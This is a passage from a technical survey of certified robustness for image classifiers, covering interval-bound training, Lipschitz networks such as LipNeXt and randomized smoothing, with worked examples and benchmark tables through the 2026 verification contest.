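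Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used interval bounds, the loosest and cheapest kind. Let $z$ be the network's scores on the unchanged image. Interval propagation gives each score a smallest value $\underline z_i$ and a largest value $\overline z_i$, and these yield a list of worst-case scores:

$$\hat z_i(\epsilon) = \begin{cases} \underline z_i(\epsilon) & \text{if } i \text{ is the correct class} \\ \overline z_i(\epsilon) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

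The training loss combines ordinary accuracy with the worst case:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. Suppose there are two classes. The correct one has a score of 4 and an interval of 2.5 to 5.5, and the other has a score of 1 and an interval of 0 to 2. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-3})$, about 0.05. The worst-case scores are 2.5 and 2, which give a loss of $\log(1+e^{-0.5})$, about 0.47. The image is certified because this is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the loss when the two scores are equal, but minimizing the loss still favors a wider gap.

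Training on this loss from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower $\kappa$ to 1/2 and raise $\epsilon$ to the target radius. They also tighten the bound at the last layer by bounding the difference between the two scores directly instead of bounding each separately. This gives a tighter bound because the same neurons feed both scores.

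Intervals are nearly useless for certifying an ordinary network, but a network can be trained so that they work. The width of an interval after a linear layer depends on the absolute values of the weights, so reducing a loss computed from the intervals discourages large weights that cancel each other on real images. This strongly restricts what the network can learn.

The approach surpassed methods with much tighter relaxations. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, it cut the share of images that were misclassified or uncertified from 19.32% to 8.05%. Gowal and colleagues measured this with a complete verifier, because a network trained on one relaxation may be easy to certify only with that relaxation. Interval bounds take so little compute that they could also train on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They certified about 6% of these images at a radius of 1/255, compared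 with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer.

### The paradox of certified training

Training with a tighter bound usually produces a worse network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits with each of five relaxations and certified it at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified images against radius.

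| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs and keeps the exact relations elsewhere. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, and CROWN-IBP uses CROWN only for the final bound, with intervals for the layers before it.

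hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so it certifies every image that intervals certify on the same network. Its best possible network must therefore be at least as good, so the problem can't be what the tighter relaxations are able to prove. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, fails to find hBox's best network, and they attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

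One is discontinuity. Take a network with a single trainable weight $w$,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

and suppose that training tries to raise the lower bound on $y$. For every $w$ up to 1 the true minimum is 1, and intervals give exactly that. CROWN has to choose one lower line for the ReLU. When $w$ is zero or negative it chooses the line 0, and its bound is 1. When $w$ is positive it switches to the line $x + w$, and its bound becomes $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero. At $w = 0.1$ the gradient favours increasing $w$, although a small decrease would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1 at once.

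hBox has jumps of its own. For two copies of the same neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, it gives a lower bound of $-1-w$ while the neurons are unstable. At $w = 1$ they become stable, and the bound jumps from −2 to the correct value of 0. Below that point the gradient favours a smaller $w$, so training moves away from the value that would make the bound exact.

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ along a fixed direction. Interval bounds change in straight pieces. CROWN and DeepZ use the slope $u/(u-l)$, a ratio of quantities that themselves depend on $\delta$, and each further layer combines more such ratios. For a network with $M$ neurons in every layer, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to

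$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}, \qquad B = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor - 1$$

where $L$ counts linear and ReLU layers separately. With nine layers of 100 neurons, this is 5.4 billion. The figure is only an upper limit, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The explanation fits the general pattern better than it fits the details. CROWN has both faults and DeepZ has only one, yet CROWN did slightly better. CROWN-IBP also has both faults, and it did better than CROWN or DeepZ. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse, and no repaired version did better than intervals. These experiments could not show what would happen if the loss became smoother while the bound stayed tight.

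### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, came closer to such a test. They left the relaxation alone and averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal N(\theta, \sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta')$$

The averaged loss is provably continuous and differentiable under a mild condition on how fast $L$ grows. In the one-weight example, the gradient of CROWN's bound at $w = 0.1$ is 1, so gradient descent moves away from the jump. Averaging with $\sigma = 0.25$ changes the gradient to about −0.82, and training moves toward the better region. With $\sigma = 1$ the gradient is about 0.14 and training moves away again, because too much averaging smooths out the jump.

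Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so the paper uses two approximations. One, PGPE, compares the losses from pairs of opposite random changes to the weights, without computing any gradients. It is very slow, but when both relaxations used it on a small network, CROWN gave better results than intervals at every radius tested, reversing their earlier order.

CROWN with smoothing compares less favourably with ordinary interval training. It certified slightly more images at small radii, with 91.53% against 91.23% on digits at 0.1 and 38.95% against 37.69% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At larger radii interval training still did better, with 77.23% against 74.28% on digits at 0.3 and 25.72% against 22.19% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require a more restricted network anyway. A complete verifier checked every network in these comparisons,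 so the loose bounds used in training did not distort the results.

The second approximation, RGS, averages the gradients at a few randomly altered weight settings and can be 40 times faster than PGPE. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, it reached 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for the best interval-based method on the same network. But RGS cannot detect jumps in the way PGPE does. In the one-weight example, every sampled gradient is 0 or 1, so their average still leads away from the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the true gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. The success of RGS shows that tight relaxations can be useful in training, but it is weaker evidence that discontinuity was the obstacle.

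CROWN remains too expensive for training CNN7, which has about 17 million parameters, so the best certified networks still come from intervals.

### Training between the two bounds

*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which runs an attack to find a bad input within the perturbation set. It then computes interval bounds only on a small box around that input, with radius $\lambda\epsilon$ for some $\lambda$ below 1. The smaller box gives narrower intervals and restricts the network less than bounding the full perturbation set would.

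MTL-IBP, a later method, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \tau\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the interval loss, so for each image some value of $\tau$ gives the true loss exactly. If the attack loss is 0.2, the interval loss 2.0 and the true loss 0.4, that $\tau$ is 1/9. Nobody knows the true loss in practice, and developers fix one $\tau$ for all images.

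Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case any longer, so a low value does not prove the network robust. The certificates are just as valid, because they come from a sound verifier run on the trained network.

Researchers claimed that each new method beat its predecessors, but their comparisons were often unfair. They usually copied older results from the literature, where the tuning had been poor and the verifiers weaker. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the methods in CTBench, tuned them all the same way and used one complete verifier. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network. The table gives their results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, this architecture reaches 91.27% accuracy on unchanged images.

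| Training method | Standard accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Standard accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | About 0% | 78.71% | About 0% |
| Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At a radius of 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better, though MTL-IBP's lead over plain interval training in certified accuracy is 8.4 points, down from 10.4 in the literature. At 8/255 that lead is only 0.13 points, and the main gain is in standard accuracy. On digits at a radius of 0.3, well-tuned interval training certified slightly more images than SABR (93.80% versus 93.68%).

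Certified training leaves little uncertainty about a network's true robustness, but the accuracy it proves is low. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, attacks left an MTL-IBP network with 36.02% accuracy and the verifier certified 35.41%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 0.6 points.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report newer results in the 2026 verification contest, whose "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed the benchmark, describes the networks as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts timeouts as certified, which gives the highest certified accuracy that a verifier with unlimited time could find.

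| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
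| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Since CTBench, standard accuracy has improved by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 5.2 on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy has barely changed, except for a gain of 1.6 points at 2/255. The comparison is rough because the verifiers differ. Progress at 8/255 has also been slow over a longer period. Gowal and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 32.04% in 2018, only 3.5 points below the 2026 figure. At the same radius, the leading adversarially trained network is about twice as accurate under attack, but that accuracy is not proven.

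Widening the network raised standard accuracy in all three settings, but its effect on robustness is harder to judge. At 2/255 it lowered certified accuracy by almost 6 points and more than doubled the number of images on which the verifier timed out before reaching a result. If most of those images are robust, the wide network may be the more robust of the two.

Of the 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 timed out, accounting for almost 35 days of computing time if run one after another. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck, since a better network has limited practical value if nobody can establish its guarantees in a reasonable time. That is plausible at 2/255, where up to 14% of images are undecided. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 points, so any large improvement has to come from training or a different kind of network. *Certified Training* reports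 that SortNet, which limits its sensitivity by design, performs well at this radius.

### What interval bounds allow in principle

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function, there is a network whose interval bounds are as accurate as one likes. This counts against one possible reason for the slow progress, which is that no network with useful interval bounds can classify photographs well.

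The absolute value shows how this can work. The obvious network for it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On the range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, interval arithmetic counts both terms at their largest and gives an upper bound of $2\delta$, twice the true value. A better network for $|x| \le 1$ cuts the output into $N$ slices of height $h = 1/N$, numbered from $k = 0$ to $N-1$:

$$s_k(x) = h - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - kh) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - kh)\big)$$

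The slices add up to $|x|$, and no slice can exceed $h$, so the double counting affects only the slice that $\delta$ partly fills. With ten slices and $\delta = 0.73$, the first seven contribute exactly 0.7 and the eighth contributes 0.06 instead of 0.03. The bound is 0.76, compared with 1.46 for the obvious network, and it is never more than $h/2$ too high.

At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is still 0.1, twice the true value. Twenty slices make it exact there, but it is then twice the true value at $\delta = 0.025$. No finite network makes the bound exact for every $\delta$. The absolute value is largest at both ends of the range, so the bound is exact only if every neuron also makes its largest contribution at both ends. For this to hold on every small range, it would have to hold at each layer back to the input, but the input has different values at the two ends.

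Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved a more general limit in 2021. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the 2020 theorem, where the function and the permitted error are chosen first and the network can depend on both. In the 2021 theorem the network comes first, so the specification can be chosen to exploit whatever looseness remains in its bounds. Similarly, with enough slices, interval analysis can prove any bound on the absolute value that leaves some room for error, but for any fixed number of slices there is a true bound it cannot prove.

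Developers choose the radius before they train, so the 2021 limit does not by itself explain the low certified accuracy on photographs. Jovanović and colleagues cite the 2020 theorem as evidence that certified training falls far short of what is theoretically possible. But the theorem helps only if there is an accurate, robust function to approximate and training can find the network that approximates it.

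## Certificates from limited sensitivity and from added noise

Two other methods, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, give certificates without bounding each neuron. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and takes a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Both methods now work with models of around a billion parameters. Nearly all their results limit the straight-line length of the change to the input ($p = 2$), while the certificates in the previous section limit the change to each pixel ($p = \infty$), so radii from the two sections are not directly comparable.

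### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lr$. The margin shrinks fastest when the leading score falls and its closest rival rises by the same amount. If each changes by $t$, the margin shrinks by $2t$ while the list of scores moves by only $\sqrt{2}\,t$. The margin can therefore shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L r$, and the answer cannot change as long as

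$$r < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For example, if $L = 1$ and the top two scores are 3 and 1, the certified radius is $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. For $p = \infty$, the same argument applies with 2 in place of $\sqrt{2}$ and with $L$ measured in the $\ell_\infty$ distance. Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless $L$ is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

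### Why layer constants multiply badly

Every network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant, but finding it exactly is hard. An easy estimate is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the greatest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, and a ReLU's is 1.

This product can be far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row still have a true constant of 1, while the product exceeds a million. With that estimate, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000007.

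Orthogonal matrices remove this error because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every direction has a stretch factor of 1, so multiplying the factors gives the exact stretch of the combined matrices. The ReLUs between the layers can still make the estimate loose, because they set negative values to zero and so shrink some distances. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use other activations, such as the absolute value or a function that sorts pairs of numbers.

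Limiting $L$ to 1 does not, in principle, have to reduce accuracy. For any two-class classifier, let the score be the input's distance from the decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. Moving the input by $r$ changes this score by at most $r$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The score classifies every input as the original classifier does, and its absolute value equals the largest radius that can be certified. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that one family of networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any such score on a bounded region. As with the 2020 theorem on interval bounds, training may still not find such a network. In practice, developers encourage large margins by subtracting an amount such as $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ from the correct class's score during training, so that this score has to exceed the others by more than that amount.

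### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks have had at most 32 million parameters, partly because keeping their matrices orthogonal is expensive. An ordinary training step changes the entries of a matrix separately and spoils its orthogonality. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead multiply each orthogonal matrix $X$ by another orthogonal matrix at every step:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A$$

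In two dimensions, $A$ has zeros on its diagonal and $\pm\theta$ elsewhere, and $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$. Rotating an orthogonal matrix keeps it orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but training steps are small, so the first terms of its series, $I + A + A^2/2$, are usually enough. For a rotation by 0.01 radians, this approximation changes lengths by about one part in 800 million. The training program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data to stop such errors from building up. The certificate still depends on how accurately the computer maintains orthogonality.

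An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring positions, and most do this with convolutions, which take weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, divided among four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest as they are.

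All radii in the results tables are straight-line distances. A radius of 1 allows one colour value to change across its whole range, or 1,000 values to change by 8 levels each on the scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues trained some networks with extra images from a generative model.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
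|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million, extra images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra training images, the larger network certified fewer images at the two larger radii. This is an example of robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training. Adding synthetic images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points, far more than doubling its size did.

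For ImageNet, the team trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Network on ImageNet | Standard accuracy (36/255) | Certified, 36/255 | Standard accuracy (radius 1) | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million, extra images | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
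| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's, and its standard accuracy is more than twice as high. The evidence that scale helps is weaker at a radius of 36/255, where BRONet comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters, though it used extra training images. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters still raised certified accuracy, but only by about a point at each radius.

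### Why attention resists a Lipschitz bound

LipNeXt does not use transformer attention because nobody has a simple way to limit attention's sensitivity. The weights in attention depend on the input, so its sensitivity also varies with the input.

Take a sequence of three numbers, $q$, $s$ and $-s$. In its simplest form, attention replaces $q$ with a weighted average of all three, with weights proportional to $e^{q \cdot q}$, $e^{qs}$ and $e^{-qs}$. At $q = 0$ the weights are equal and the average is 0. If $q$ then rises slightly, the average rises by

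$$\frac{1 + 2s^2}{3}$$

times as much. The factor is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, so no single Lipschitz constant covers every input.

Transformers usually rescale their internal values with layer normalization, but this step can amplify changes without limit when the values are nearly equal. Computing the attention weights from squared distances instead of dot products gives a finite bound on how much attention can amplify changes, though the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified with such bounds at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier built on a transformer because it needs no bound on the network's sensitivity.

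### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $g$, by a vote. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, and $g$ gives the answer that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

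Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. The theorem states that the answer of $g$ cannot change within a straight-line distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. If $p_A$ is above one half, setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ is always valid and gives the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

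The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. Changing the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. A classifier that is wrong on a fixed share of the original cloud loses most if its errors lie where the move raises the density of the cloud most. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on position along the direction of $\delta$, and increases in that direction. In the worst case, then, $f$ is right on one side of a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$ and wrong on the other. Along this direction, the noise is a single normal variable, so the plane lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After a move of length $r$ towards the plane, the top class still has a probability of at least

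$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when $r$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 0.5 \times 2.326 = 1.163$. After a change of length 1, which is two standard deviations of the noise, at least 62.8% of the votes still go to the same class. At length 1.163, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

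The certificate is for $g$, not for the base classifier $f$, which may have an adversarial example right next to $x$. A point like that makes up a negligible part of the noise cloud and hardly affects the vote. The certificate is therefore consistent with the evidence from handwritten digits that good performance under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to the worst small change.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. For any change longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ but gives a different answer after the vote. If $f$ is linear, the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, it may be smaller than that distance, because their errors need not lie beyond a plane.

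Smoothing also limits sensitivity, but it does so by adding noise, whereas LipNeXt builds the limit into its layers. Brau and colleagues point out that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the probability of each class gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, for every base classifier. The difference between two such scores therefore changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, which gives the same radius as the theorem.

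### How sampling caps the radius

For a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program first runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class. It then runs $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with probability 99.9%. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ with the bound in place of $p_A$, and otherwise it abstains.

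Even a unanimous vote does not prove that $p_A$ is 1. If all $n$ samples agree and the permitted failure probability is $\alpha$, the best lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest radius the program can ever return is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

The table shows this limit for $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
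|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Certifying the radius of 1.163 in the example above requires at least 999 of 1,000 samples to agree, or about 99,100 of 100,000. Beyond a few thousand samples, each tenfold increase adds only about 0.3 to the largest certifiable radius at this noise level. On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds.

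### What "with probability 99.9%" covers

The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the program return a radius that is too large, not the share of changes within the radius that succeed. If the radius is not too large, no change within it alters the answer of $g$.

The figure applies to each certificate separately. Over 10,000 images, the program could return up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the risk requires many more samples. The risk can't be reduced to zero, but the formula suggests that making it very small requires only a modest increase in samples. A failure probability of one in ten million per image holds the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 images to 0.1%. With 100,000 samples, that lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ,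 and about 2.3 times as many samples would restore it.

The certificate applies to the exact vote of $g$, but a deployed system has to estimate that vote by sampling again for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues give a prediction procedure that returns the wrong class with probability at most $\alpha$, but it may abstain, and the guarantee does not limit how often. In tests on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more frequent by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly even.

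### Denoising before the vote

A classifier trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so the correct class would rarely win a large majority of its predictions on noisy copies of an image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to use an existing classifier without retraining it, by placing a separate network in front of it to remove the noise.

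In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced that denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. They trained nothing new for ImageNet. For each noisy copy, their program finds the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches $\sigma$, removes the noise in a single step and passes the result to a standard classifier. Running all the denoising steps produced sharper pictures but worse classifications, because the diffusion model tended to add details that were not in the original. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier, a transformer, has 305 million.

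The table gives their results on 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 samples each, again in straight-line distance.

| Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2 | Certified, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

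The zeros appear because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 samples, the limit is 0.80 for the first row, 1.60 for the second and 3.20 for the third. The paper's headline results are the best figures in each column, but anyone who deploys the system has to choose one row. Only the third row can certify anything at a radius of 2, and its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50.0% instead of 71.1%. At a radius of 3, other methods did better, reaching up to 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model generates misleading content when the noise is very strong.

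Two later methods address these weaknesses. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level $\sigma$ vary between images. They prove that the theorem still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region around each image. To ensure this, they use one smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and another to choose the class. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added. They report gains on ImageNet of 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1 and 9.1% at 1.5. The extra classifier increases the computation needed for inference by about 60%.

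Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) aim mainly to reduce computation in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. Some successors to the diffusion method denoise in several steps or classify several denoised versions of each copy, and one, DensePure, took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. Lei and colleagues train a single network to represent an image the same way at different noise levels, which makes a separate denoiser unnecessary. They report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than Carlini and colleagues, by 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at large radii, with about 85 times less computation.

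### The two methods at equal radius

On ImageNet, at a straight-line radius of 1, the diffusion method certifies 54.3% of images and the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Part of this lead comes from the additional images used to train the diffusion method's classifier, but Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019 without additional images. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The diffusion method certifies 71.1% at 0.5, and it would certify at least as many at 0.14, because an image certified at one radius is also certified at any smaller one. The difference is far larger than the sampling error from testing on 1,000 images, which is about 3 points either way.

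The methods are closer on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues adapted their classifier to denoised images and reached a certified accuracy of 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 91.2%. The classifier's certified accuracy at 108/255, or about 0.42, must lie between those two figures, well above LipNeXt's 55.8%. At the two smaller radii reported for LipNeXt, its results fall within the range the published figures allow for smoothing, so either method could be ahead.

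LipNeXt certifies an image with one run of the network, without sampling. The diffusion method needs 10,000 runs per image on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10, which is why researchers often test smoothing on only part of a test set. This difference may matter more than accuracy for a system that has to certify each answer as it gives it.

### Small changes to every pixel

Both methods lose much of their strength when the specification limits the change to each pixel instead of the total length. If each of $d$ values may change by up to $\epsilon$, the perturbation set is a box whose corners lie at a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A certificate of straight-line radius $R$ therefore covers the whole box only if

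$$\epsilon \le \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The divisor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at the usual resolution. No better conversion is possible for Gaussian smoothing, because the tightness result shows that the set certifiable from the votes alone is exactly a ball. Blum, Kumar and Yang, each with colleagues, showed in 2020 that the certifiable per-pixel radius also shrinks with dimension for other kinds of noise.

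On CIFAR-10 the loss is tolerable at small radii. Certifying a per-pixel limit of 2/255 requires a straight-line radius of 0.43, so the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certified at 0.5 also holds for this limit. This nearly matches the 66.0% from the best interval-based training, and the smoothed classifier has higher standard accuracy. LipNeXt's largest radius, 108/255, covers slightly less than 2/255 per pixel. But a per-pixel limit of 8/255 requires a straight-line radius of 1.74, and the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy has already fallen to 35.5% at a radius of 1. Interval-based training reaches that level at the full 8/255.

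Higher resolution can make up for some of the loss. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same image stays recognisable under stronger noise because the noise in neighbouring pixels partly averages out. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by four. If $\sigma$ can also rise fourfold without changing the vote, the per-pixel radius stays the same.

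This has not been enough for ImageNet. Covering the RobustBench leaderboard's per-pixel limit of 4/255 requires a straight-line radius of 6.09. With $\sigma = 1$, a noise level that cuts the diffusion method's standard accuracy to 60%, certifying that radius for a single image would take about 12 billion samples, all classified the same way.

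## Proofs built from an understanding of the network's mechanism

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs. A verifier also uses the weights, but it applies the same procedure whether they implement a tidy algorithm or are random. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Some hope that a correct explanation will show which cases matter and so make proofs much shorter.

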